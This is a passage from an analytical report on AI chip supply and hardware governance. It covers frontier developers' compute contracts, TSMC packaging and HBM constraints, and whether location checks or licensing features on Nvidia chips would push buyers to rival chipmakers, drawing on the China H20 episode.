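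### OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the systems went into service. The arrangement has since changed. Jensen Huang said in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to deploying Nvidia systems at large scale by 2030, according to *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese financial news report. Huang put existing and planned capacity at about 12 gigawatts, possibly rising to 16. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $600 billion. It adds that Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and agreed to more than $100 billion of credit support for a data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips.

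OpenAI's agreement with AMD came two weeks after the letter of intent and covers 6 gigawatts of Instinct chips. AMD also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. Besides needing computing power, OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to take AMD's chips.

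A week later OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design itself. The first of these, Jalapeno, is now shipping. The AMD and Broadcom agreements total 16 gigawatts, which equals Huang's higher figure for Nvidia and exceeds his lower figure of 12.

Those totals make OpenAI look less dependent on Nvidia than it is. It planned to use AMD's chips for inference, and Jalapeno is an inference chip. OpenAI also committed billions of dollars on Christmas Eve 2025 to Cerebras, a start-up that makes inference chips, according to Weinberg in *Cerebras' Plum OpenAI Deal Is a Double-Edged Sword*. These chips can generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has no publicly known fleet of non-Nvidia chips that could take over its largest pretraining runs.

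OpenAI depends on Nvidia for now, but TPUs could change that. In mid-2025 it said it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale, according to CGTN's *OpenAI says no plans to use Google's AI chips at scale* (2025). It has apparently reversed that position, though Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) relies on one person familiar with the matter, who said the final terms weren't yet known. Both companies declined to comment. Parekh describes more informative evidence, a job listing for an engineer to lead the tuning of OpenAI's frontier models on TPUs for both training and inference. OpenAI would have less reason to hire for training if it only wanted cheaper inference.

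### Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because it had to describe them in the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which says the agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft agreement for which Microsoft never delivers the capacity. The minimums in the table come from the amended filing of November 2, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Together they make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure.

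Press accounts put the TPU portion of the commitments at about $400 billion. Parekh reaches that figure by adding three items from the original filing:

- $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom
- $114.5 billion in minimum spending with Google's cloud business, since raised to $121.3 billion
- $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity due between 2028 and 2031

The sum is uncertain because the filing doesn't show how much of the Google cloud spending is for TPUs, and Google also rents out Nvidia chips. The last item is an estimate that depends on delivery and prices, and Anthropic leaves it out of its table of obligations. The total is $286 billion to $311 billion if it includes only what is certainly for TPUs, and up to $433 billion if it includes everything and uses Google's higher minimum.

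The Broadcom leases alone would be enough for very large training runs. Epoch AI found roughly $35 billion of debt behind Anthropic's first leased TPU systems, which total a little over a gigawatt. At that price, $161.2 billion would pay for about 4.6 gigawatts, or somewhat less after interest. That fits with Broadcom's statements that one gigawatt is already under way and, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, another 3.5 gigawatts will follow from 2027. Even at the efficiency of today's TPUs, those 4.5 gigawatts would provide about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 2.9 million needed to complete a run of 10^28 operations in 100 days.

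Most of the computing deals Anthropic announced in 2025 have since grown. In October 2025 it planned to use up to a million TPUs and to bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026. The following April it signed for several gigawatts more. Anthropic also originally agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's cloud, while Nvidia and Microsoft would invest up to $10 billion and $5 billion in Anthropic, respectively. Anthropic's minimum purchase is now $44.9 billion, over a period that began only in November 2026.

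Amazon remains Anthropic's primary training partner through Project Rainier, a Trainium cluster already in operation, according to Tom's Hardware. The new Amazon agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, according to the investment site inter.capital. AMD has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 chips. The first half should arrive by mid-2027, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026).

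Anthropic has recently become more reliant on Nvidia. Between May and October 2026 it agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors 2026) reports that SpaceX earned almost exactly the same amount from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If the two sums are the same money, about half of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending went on SpaceX's Nvidia chips. Those chips would make up a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power, because Anthropic says short-term capacity costs significantly more. Zinner reports that the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month,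 or $9.3 billion a quarter, once all the capacity is delivered.

A governance feature on Nvidia's chips would therefore have affected much of Anthropic's work in late 2026, but would probably affect less of it as the company's long-term capacity arrives. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and expects to have 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, according to Parekh's *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (2026). The TPU leases, the Trainium agreement and the AMD agreement add up to about 11.5 gigawatts, or three-quarters of the 2028 figure. That share is an upper limit, because some of those chips won't arrive until after 2028 and two of the three agreements are for "up to" a stated amount.

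Much of the contracted capacity isn't available yet. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. About $213.8 billion of the total commitments are conditional or can be terminated. For example, the AMD agreement depends partly on pricing and financing, and a $34.9 billion commitment to the neocloud Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure its building.

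The filing gives little detail about training. According to Downing, less than a third of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, but that figure covers all chips together. In April Anthropic said that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, without giving each one's share. Anthropic counts as able to train without Nvidia because it has large fleets of both TPUs and Trainium chips. Without Nvidia, it would depend heavily on Google and Amazon, which are also its competitors. The prospectus warns investors that the two companies could put their own computing needs first.

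### Google and Oracle

Google can train without Nvidia chips, and without a contract with another AI developer or cloud company, because it has its own TPUs. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects the company to ship Google "tens of billions of dollars worth of processors" a year for the next several years (Wheatley, 2026, *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*). Google's cloud business buys Nvidia chips for its customers, so a requirement on Nvidia would affect Google's chip rentals more than its own training.

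Until recently, almost anyone who wanted TPUs had to get them from Google. In 2026 Google began selling them directly to some customers, and on October 27 Oracle announced that it would rent them out from 2027. Parekh calls this the first time a major cloud company other than Google has offered them. Oracle is buying both versions of the newest generation, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, for large customers that it shares with Google. OpenAI may be one, since Oracle already builds data centres for it, but neither company has named any.

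Oracle's plan gives developers a second large supplier of TPUs but does not add a source of production. It also weakens the assumption that nearly all TPUs sit in data centres that Google runs, which might otherwise make them easy to govern.

### Meta

Among developers without their own frontier training chip, Meta spreads its purchases most evenly across suppliers. In February 2026 it agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The same month it signed an agreement with AMD for 6 gigawatts of chips. The first gigawatt will use a version of the MI450 that AMD is adapting for Meta, according to Channel Post MEA's *AMD and Meta Expanded Their Partnership to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*.

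Meta then agreed to rent TPUs from Google for several years. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*, citing The Information, reports that the TPUs are for developing new AI models and that Meta was considering buying some from 2027. This is one of the few contracts by an Nvidia customer in which model development is the stated purpose. Meta also has its own chip, MTIA, but Broadcom describes the next version as built for inference and for recommending posts and advertisements.

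Meta therefore counts as mixed. About a fifth of its computing power was on AMD chips by the end of 2025, and it now also has access to TPUs. But its known large training runs used Nvidia chips, so it is unclear from the contracts how soon it could move a frontier run to the alternatives.

### SpaceXAI and Microsoft

Of the leading developers, SpaceXAI depends most clearly on Nvidia. It trained Grok 4 on Nvidia chips, which also make up the fleet that it uses and rents to Anthropic. A governance feature on those chips would apply to both companies. If SpaceXAI lost the use of Nvidia hardware, it would have to port its software to other chips and compete with larger customers for TPUs and Trainium chips.

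Microsoft depends on Nvidia for training too, though it has more choices. It also buys AMD chips and designs its own chip, Maia, whose latest version it built for inference. Microsoft said in August 2025 that it had trained MAI-1-preview, one of its own language models, on about 15,000 H100s. It also needs Nvidia chips for cloud customers who ask for them. In October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies is running late. It therefore has fewer usable chips than its contracts suggest.

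### Why developers bought other chips

Developers and suppliers explain these contracts mainly by cost and supply. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said Anthropic ordered TPUs because they perform well for their price. Anthropic's prospectus describes software that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip, which the company says lowers costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. 财联社 attributes OpenAI's interest in TPUs to the rising cost of inference, a shortage of chips, and the weak bargaining position of a customer with one main supplier.

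Nvidia announced its first compulsory governance feature in late November 2026, after all of these contracts were signed, and it applies only to foreign neoclouds, so nobody signed them to escape such a feature. The contracts are good evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can work with several chipmakers, but they don't show how any of these companies would respond to a new rule. A developer that buys TPUs to save money might accept a location check on its Nvidia chips, since the check would be a small burden, but object to a licence that could stop a training run halfway through.

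The contract terms affect how much it would cost to leave Nvidia. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI under agreements that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments run until 2033 with Google and 2036 with Amazon. To cut its use of Nvidia chips, Anthropic could give up most of what it rents from SpaceXAI within months and keep using the Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips it has to pay for anyway. It would still owe Microsoft for Nvidia capacity. OpenAI would find leaving harder, because it has promised Nvidia hundreds of billions of dollars and relies on Nvidia's credit for the data centre in Ohio.

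## Could rival chipmakers produce enough to replace Nvidia?

Rival chipmakers would need at least several years to replace all of Nvidia's output. They could probably raise their share of new AI computing power from about a third to more than half in two or three years, or sooner if Nvidia lost orders, because they could take over much of the production capacity it stopped using.

### How an AI chip gets made

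Nvidia and most of its rivals depend on the same suppliers. TSMC makes their processors on silicon discs called wafers. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all need wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a Chinese analysis that collects investment banks' forecasts.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Notebookcheck cites an estimate from late 2025 that SK Hynix had more than half of the HBM market, and Samsung and Micron had roughly a quarter each.

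TSMC then joins the parts in a packaging process called CoWoS, which places the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer called an interposer. The interposer's wires are fine enough to carry several terabytes of data a second, which the wider wires on an ordinary circuit board can't do.

Making an advanced wafer takes roughly three to four months, and packaging and testing take another month or two. Epoch AI allows three to six months for installation. A chip therefore comes into use about seven to twelve months after TSMC starts making it.

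Adding production capacity usually takes longer. The factory dates in the table come from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, which 张 (2026) covers in *台积电法说会*. The HBM date is a forecast by the South Korean broker Meritz Securities, reported in 박's *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?* (2026). The shorter equipment time comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and the longer one from 华尔街见闻.

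| Input | Suppliers | When more capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | TSMC | New factories due in early 2027 (Taiwan), the third quarter of 2027 (Arizona) and 2028 (Taiwan and Japan) |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mid-to-late 2028 or after, for money invested in August 2026 |
| CoWoS and similar packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | At least seven to nine months for equipment, and over a year for some machines |

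### Who gets the packaging

TSMC could package about 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2022. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts the figure at 130,000 by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028. Forecasts for 2027 range from 170,000 to more than 200,000. Taiwan's ASE (with its subsidiary SPIL) and the American company Amkor offer similar packaging, and together should reach about 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 80,000 a year later. All these figures are analysts' estimates. They don't quite agree, since TSMC's 130,000 and the other companies' 50,000 add up to 180,000, while the bank UBS estimates 160,000 for the whole industry.

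The next table gives Morgan Stanley's forecast of how many CoWoS wafers each customer will want, as 华尔街见闻 reports it. Some customers will get fewer wafers than they want.

| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Wafers in 2027 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | About 1.2 million | GPUs, server processors, network switches |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 484,000 | TPUs, other custom AI chips, network switches |
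| AMD | 130,000 | 530,000 | Instinct chips, server processors |
| Amazon | 88,000 | 126,000 | Trainium and an inference chip |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 180,000 | Google's TPU 8t |
| Others | 46,000 | 140,000 | Custom AI chips, networking |
| Total | 1.38 million | 2.68 million | |

Nvidia's share falls from 56% to about 45%, but not all of the difference goes to rival AI chips. About 50,000 of AMD's wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027 are for server processors. Without them, AMD's demand still more than triples, from 80,000 wafers to 260,000. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, also links AMD's gain to demand for processors that support AI agents. Broadcom's wafers are harder to divide between AI chips and other products. 华尔街见闻 describes Broadcom's main product as network switches, but CRN reports that custom AI chips brought in 73%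 of the company's AI revenue in its latest quarter, so those chips probably take most of its wafers.

Packaging supply might come close to meeting this demand. If the industry's capacity grows steadily from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to the 250,000 that UBS expects a year later, it will total 2.46 million wafers for 2027. That is almost equal to UBS's demand forecast of 2.475 million and 8% below Morgan Stanley's. Another estimate is a shortfall of about 700,000 wafers, which would make sense if it included little packaging outside TSMC, since TSMC alone would package 2.04 million at 170,000 a month.

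### Who gets the memory

HBM looks scarcer. SK Hynix disclosed in October that customers had asked for more than twice as much as it could supply, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Long-term contracts with 14 customers covered more than half of its planned production for 2027 and 2028. Together with deals still under negotiation, its contracts covered everything it could make through 2029.

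鲍 (2026) reports in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”* that all three HBM makers had allocated their 2027 output by early August 2026. Memory buyers typically got 60% to 70% of what they wanted, and many paid deposits to secure it. These negotiations took place mainly in July and August, so a company that decided in December 2026 to buy more would have missed them.

The best breakdown of HBM demand by customer is for 2028. Meritz asked sources in the supply chain in August and found that Broadcom wanted 35 billion to 40 billion gigabits, Nvidia 30 billion, Google 20 billion and AMD 10 billion. These requests total 1.7 to 1.8 times the 55 billion gigabits that market researchers had forecast for the entire HBM market that year.

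Nvidia's request is less than a third of that total, but the total may count some memory twice, because Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs. If Broadcom's request already includes all of Google's, Nvidia's share is nearly 40%. Buyers who expect rationing also tend to request more than they need.

Memory makers can produce more HBM without new factories by making less ordinary memory. 박 reports Meritz's estimate that each unit of HBM capacity displaces three to four units of ordinary memory capacity. Makers of phones and personal computers, which already have low priority, would lose the most.

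### The scarcest input

HBM is probably the scarcest input in late 2026. Its price could more than double in 2027, according to Han's *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (2026), though part of the rise is because the newest type costs more to make. By comparison, TSMC may raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%, though it hasn't confirmed this (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Even Nvidia has had to cut the memory bandwidth of its Vera Rubin system by 13%, which allowed more of the available HBM to meet its standard.

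The next constraint is CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory. Suppliers put the shortfall at about 20% and expected it to halve by the end of 2026. Processor wafers are also in short supply. UBS expects TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines at 108% to 109% of rated capacity in both 2026 and 2027.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, suggested in September that the main limit might lie outside the chip industry. "We can ship significantly more," he told analysts who thought Broadcom's forecast was too low. He doubted that customers could install the chips in time, because they lacked sites and construction was delayed. But he also mentioned the memory shortage, and said Broadcom would raise its forecast if it could secure more supply.

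TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was more optimistic six weeks later. In 张's transcript, Wei says TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, and that the results so far were good. Neither executive is neutral, since Tan was defending a cautious forecast and Wei was defending heavy spending on new factories. TSMC's packaging lines were still full in late November, which suggests that a lack of data-centre space hadn't yet led customers to cut their orders. Power and buildings are probably the tighter limit for some companies, such as Microsoft, whose rented capacity was late, but not for the industry as a whole.

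A shortage of power wouldn't protect Nvidia from its rivals, because the owner of a new data centre can install TPUs instead of Nvidia chips if it decides early enough. If Broadcom does have chips that customers can't install, a buyer switching from Nvidia would have room for them.

### Forecasts for Google's TPUs

GF Securities, a Chinese broker, expects Google's TPU shipments to rise from 2.9 million in 2025 to 4.5 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027 (Duprey, 2026, *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*). Google hasn't committed to these numbers.

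The 2026 figure of 4.5 million TPUs looks high. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million in the six months to early August, which leaves about 3.2 million for the other six months. MediaTek could supply only part of those.

The 2027 figure fits the packaging forecasts better. 华尔街见闻 links MediaTek's 180,000 wafers to about 3.6 million TPUs, or 20 per wafer. At that rate, 8.8 million TPUs need about 440,000 wafers, and Morgan Stanley expects Broadcom and MediaTek to want 664,000 in total. If each TPU counted as 2.5 H100s, the average for Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026, Google would add 22 million H100-equivalents in one year. That is more than all the chip designers that Epoch AI tracks had sold, combined, by the end of 2025.

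TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports that the broker Fubon expects Google to produce 12 million to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs in 2028. Fubon expects Nvidia to sell 12.4 million data-centre GPUs that year, up from 8.2 million in 2026. Google could therefore match Nvidia in number of chips, though not necessarily in computing power. TechSpot files the story under rumours, and the forecast depends on packaging that doesn't exist yet. Fubon expects Google's needs to more than double from 2027 and doubts that TSMC can meet them alone.

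Intel is the most likely extra source of advanced packaging. Its EMIB process connects the parts of a chip with small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, which takes a third to a fifth as much silicon and costs 30% to 50% less per chip, according to 华尔街见闻. Google has reportedly ordered EMIB packaging for millions of TPUs after testing it. But a package designed for EMIB doesn't work with the main version of TSMC's CoWoS, so a chip designer has to choose between them early. Intel can therefore help with Google's next generation of TPUs, but it can't quickly take over one designed for CoWoS. Nvidia also plans to use EMIB for a later GPU, so rivals won't get all of Intel's capacity. Every chip Intel packages also still needs HBM.

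### How much more would rivals have to make?

Suppose that rivals plan to supply 35% of new computing power, about their current share, and that buyers want 55% from them. If the total stays the same, rivals have to produce

0.55 ÷ 0.35 = 1.57

times as much as planned, or 57% more. Nvidia's output would fall from 65% of the total to 45%, a drop of 31%.

If rivals had to rely entirely on new capacity, the timing would probably depend on HBM supply. Meritz forecasts that new investment will not produce more memory until mid-to-late 2028. After packaging and installation, the extra chips would be running in late 2028 or early 2029, at least two years after buyers decided to switch.

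Rivals may make similar gains even if no customer leaves Nvidia. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the share of CoWoS wafers going to companies other than Nvidia will rise from 44% in 2026 to 55% in 2027, a factor of 1.25. At that pace, a rise by a factor of 1.57 would take two years. Leaving out AMD's and Nvidia's server processors lowers the annual factor to about 1.2 and increases the time to two and a half years. Replacing Nvidia completely would require 2.9 times the rivals' planned output, which would take about five or six years at these rates. These estimates are rough because a wafer can yield very different amounts of computing power and no forecast shows that the trend will last beyond 2027.

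### If Nvidia lost orders

Scarcity will largely prevent buyers from leaving Nvidia for most of 2027. The HBM makers have allocated their 2027 output and TSMC's packaging lines are full, so a buyer who objects to a governance feature will find no spare TPUs to buy. Over a longer period buyers could switch, because cancelling an order for Nvidia chips also reduces demand for the wafers, memory and packaging that would have gone into them, and rivals could then buy those inputs.

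TSMC already moves capacity between customers. UBS expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output to rise from 10% in 2026 to 30% in 2027, while Apple's falls from 38% to 14%. In September, Amazon's chip unit got more 3-nanometre capacity as it sent more AI chip designs to TSMC, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). TSMC also gives AI chips priority on its CoWoS packaging lines, so the designers of server processors are taking their orders to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026).

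In the example above, Nvidia's lost orders would free enough inputs for 20% of all new computing power, exactly what the rivals lack. If a fraction *f* of those inputs reached them, their share would be

35% + *f* × 20%.

With half of the inputs, rivals would reach 45% and would have to wait for new capacity to gain the remaining ten percentage points. This assumes that rivals get as much computing power as Nvidia from the same wafers and memory. If they got only 80% as much, a full transfer would raise their output to 51 units and leave Nvidia with 45. Rivals would still have 53% of new computing power, but the total would shrink by 4%.

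A transfer would take time even if everyone cooperated. Each chip designer tests a supplier's HBM before using it, and a packaging line set up for Nvidia's chips may need changes for a TPU. If this takes a few months, and making and installing the chips takes another seven to twelve, buyers would have the first replacements running after about a year. A full shift to 55% would probably take 12 to 18 months. That is faster than building new capacity, but in the meantime many buyers would have to use Nvidia chips or go without.

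Nvidia's contracts could slow the transfer further. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the company's commitments at $390 billion, or $540 billion for suppliers and customers together. Memory commitments alone were $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

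Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to late October and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. If the whole $390 billion is for supplies, it would cover more than three years of costs at that quarter's rate, or about a year and a half if costs grow 20% a quarter, as revenue just did.

If Nvidia lost orders, it could keep using its reserved supplies and find other buyers by cutting its prices, which its large profit margin would easily allow. Rivals would then get few extra inputs, and some customers who wanted to leave might stay for the discount. Nvidia could also ask its suppliers to release it from part of its commitments. The HBM makers would have good reason to agree while they can resell the memory immediately, perhaps at a higher price. They would be less willing if demand for AI chips were falling everywhere, but then rivals would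 have less trouble finding supplies.

Rivals have reserved supplies as well. Broadcom expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years, and its request for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 is larger than Nvidia's. SK Hynix's long-term contracts cover only part of its planned 2028 output, so rivals have some room to bid for the rest, although negotiations are far along.

These limits apply to the market as a whole, but a single large developer can get around them by outbidding others. A 100-day training run like Grok 4's would need only about 7% of the computing power in the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. Even if scarcity kept most of Nvidia's customers from leaving at once, one well-funded developer could still train a frontier model on other chips. Smaller buyers would then have to wait longer or pay more.

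## Would features on Nvidia chips alone drive buyers to its rivals?

A location check probably wouldn't drive buyers to Nvidia's rivals, because it would cost them far less than switching to another company's chips. A licensing feature that can stop a chip from working might drive away some large developers, especially those that expect the authority to refuse them a licence.

### The buyer's choice

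A buyer gains by switching when

*b* > *g* + *K*/*N*,

where *b* is the burden of the feature per chip, *g* is the value lost per chip by using a rival's, *K* is the one-off cost of porting and *N* is the number of chips the buyer would move. All the amounts cover a chip's whole working life.

Porting software to a rival's chips costs large buyers less per chip. As an illustration, suppose porting costs $100 million, which is towards the low end for a large laboratory. A buyer moving 100,000 chips would pay $1,000 per chip, about 2% of the $43,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's B300. A buyer moving 1,000 chips would pay $100,000 per chip, more than twice what the chip costs, although a small laboratory could probably port its software for less than $4 million, or $4,000 per chip. Even if porting cost $800 million, a developer with a million chips would pay only $800 for each.

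The value a buyer loses by switching, *g*, depends on price and speed. If the ported software achieves 30% of a chip's peak speed instead of 40%, each chip does a quarter less work, which is worth about $10,750 on a $43,000 chip. A lower price can cancel that loss or turn it into a gain. Google's Ironwood TPU served a model at lower cost than Nvidia's B200 in some tests, so a buyer with that kind of work has a reason to switch even if Nvidia's chips have no governance feature.

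The table shows the burden at which switching becomes worthwhile for buyers. The last column expresses that burden as the chance that an authority permanently disables a new $43,000 chip.

| Buyer | *g* | *K*/*N* | Switches if *b* exceeds | Equivalent chance of losing the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, software already ported, rival's chip equally good | $0 | $0 | $0 | Any |
| 100,000 chips, rival's chip equally good | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 2.3% |
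| 100,000 chips, rival's chip does a quarter less work | $10,750 | $1,000 | $11,750 | 27% |
| 1,000 chips, rival's chip equally good | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Never worth switching |

Large buyers can therefore leave Nvidia most easily, but they also need the most chips, and rivals have few to spare before 2028 unless Nvidia loses orders. A shortage raises *g* in the inequality. At $2 per chip-hour, a buyer that waits a year for a replacement loses about $17,500 worth of computing per chip, though it avoids most of that loss if it can keep using Nvidia chips while it waits.

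### A location check and a licence

A location check costs very little. At the high end of Avellar and Grunewald's estimates, the firmware and four years of landmark servers would cost $51 million, or $51 per chip for a million chips. Owners would also have to explain chips that stop replying. If 0.45% of chips fail each year and explaining each failure costs $1,000, that adds $18 per chip over four years, for a total of $69. If a rival's chip were equally good and porting cost $100 million, a buyer would have to switch more than 1.4 million chips to save money.

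Mistakes could cost more. A cloud company that Nvidia wrongly suspected of smuggling might lose its supply while it cleared its name.

The burden of a licence depends on what the buyer expects the authority to do. A short interruption is cheap by the standards of frontier training. If a licensing fault idled the 146,000 H100s needed for a run like Grok 4's, each week of lost time would cost about $49 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $336 per chip. The stoppage would have to last about three weeks to match a porting cost of $1,000 per chip, although the developer could also lose customers if its model were late.

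A permanent refusal is much worse. A developer that sees a 5% chance of losing its chips early in their life faces an expected loss of $2,150 per chip, enough to make it switch to an equally good rival. A developer that trusts the authority might put the chance at 0.1%, an expected loss of $43 per chip, and stay with Nvidia.

That difference matters for a rule about frontier training because the developers who expect the highest burden are the ones planning runs that the authority would refuse. Nvidia could keep nearly all its customers and lose only the few that the licence was meant to constrain. In that case, its total sales would be almost no guide to whether the rule worked.

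### China and the H20

The closest evidence comes from a dispute over whether Nvidia's H20 chip has a backdoor, which Nvidia denies. Nvidia designed the H20 to sell in China under US export rules. It has less computing power than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory suits inference. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip.

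*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator said unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely as mature. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' call for compulsory tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law doesn't usually treat a summons as a penalty.

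Chinese authorities did pressure buyers, however. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by mid-August they had sent notices discouraging H20 purchases, most strongly for government and national-security work. The notices weren't a ban. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop new H20 orders until it had finished a security review. The state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips.

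Industrial policy explains much of this pressure. According to the fuller text of Bloomberg's story in Advisor Perspectives (2025), Chinese officials were already urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20 in September 2024, eight months before members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. Some of the 2025 letters to companies included questions about why they needed the H20 when domestic chips were available. One source said the broader push also affected AMD's chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, thought Beijing was using uncertainty to create a "captive market" large enough for Huawei's output, while still letting companies buy the H20s they needed.

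National pride may have contributed too. According to the Financial Times report, the immediate trigger was a remark by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

Suspicion probably had a smaller, separate effect. China's strict guidance for government-related work resembles its earlier limits on Tesla cars and iPhones at sensitive sites and its ban on Micron's memory chips in critical infrastructure. Those cases suggest Beijing would distrust American hardware there with or without a location check. Because the regulator could cite a mere proposal in Congress, Nvidia couldn't have avoided the accusation by leaving the feature out.

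TechRadar reported that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were themselves reluctant to switch fully because Nvidia's chips performed better, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to delay a model after trouble training it on Huawei's chips. Biden administration officials estimated that running advanced models would be three to six times as expensive for Chinese companies without the H20. For these buyers *g* was so large that they would have accepted a considerable burden to keep buying from Nvidia. The regulator made switching the better choice by threatening fines that a company could avoid only by giving up Nvidia's chips.

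Later sales support that reading. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing began admitting limited numbers of the more powerful H200 for ByteDance and Tencent, and that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. This rationing protects Huawei's sales at home, though keeping chips abroad would also limit the harm from a backdoor. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China under US licences in the quarter to late October 2026. By then Nvidia had publicly released its location tool, and Chinese companies still bought its chips when both governments let them.

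Nvidia has since stopped those shipments. The brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at about 40% in 2025 and forecast about 8% for 2026. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) attributes the decline first to US export controls and then to Beijing's support for domestic chips. The exact contribution of security suspicions is unknown, since the same officials raised them and promoted Huawei. The decline is therefore poor evidence that a location check drives away customers who are free to choose.

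### The Pentium III and the mining limiter

Two older cases involved buyers who could choose freely. In January 1999 Intel announced that each new Pentium III processor would contain a unique serial number. Websites and software could read the number, so privacy groups feared that companies would use it to track people across the internet. The groups called for a boycott of Intel products under the slogan "Big Brother Inside", a parody of Intel's own, according to the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*.

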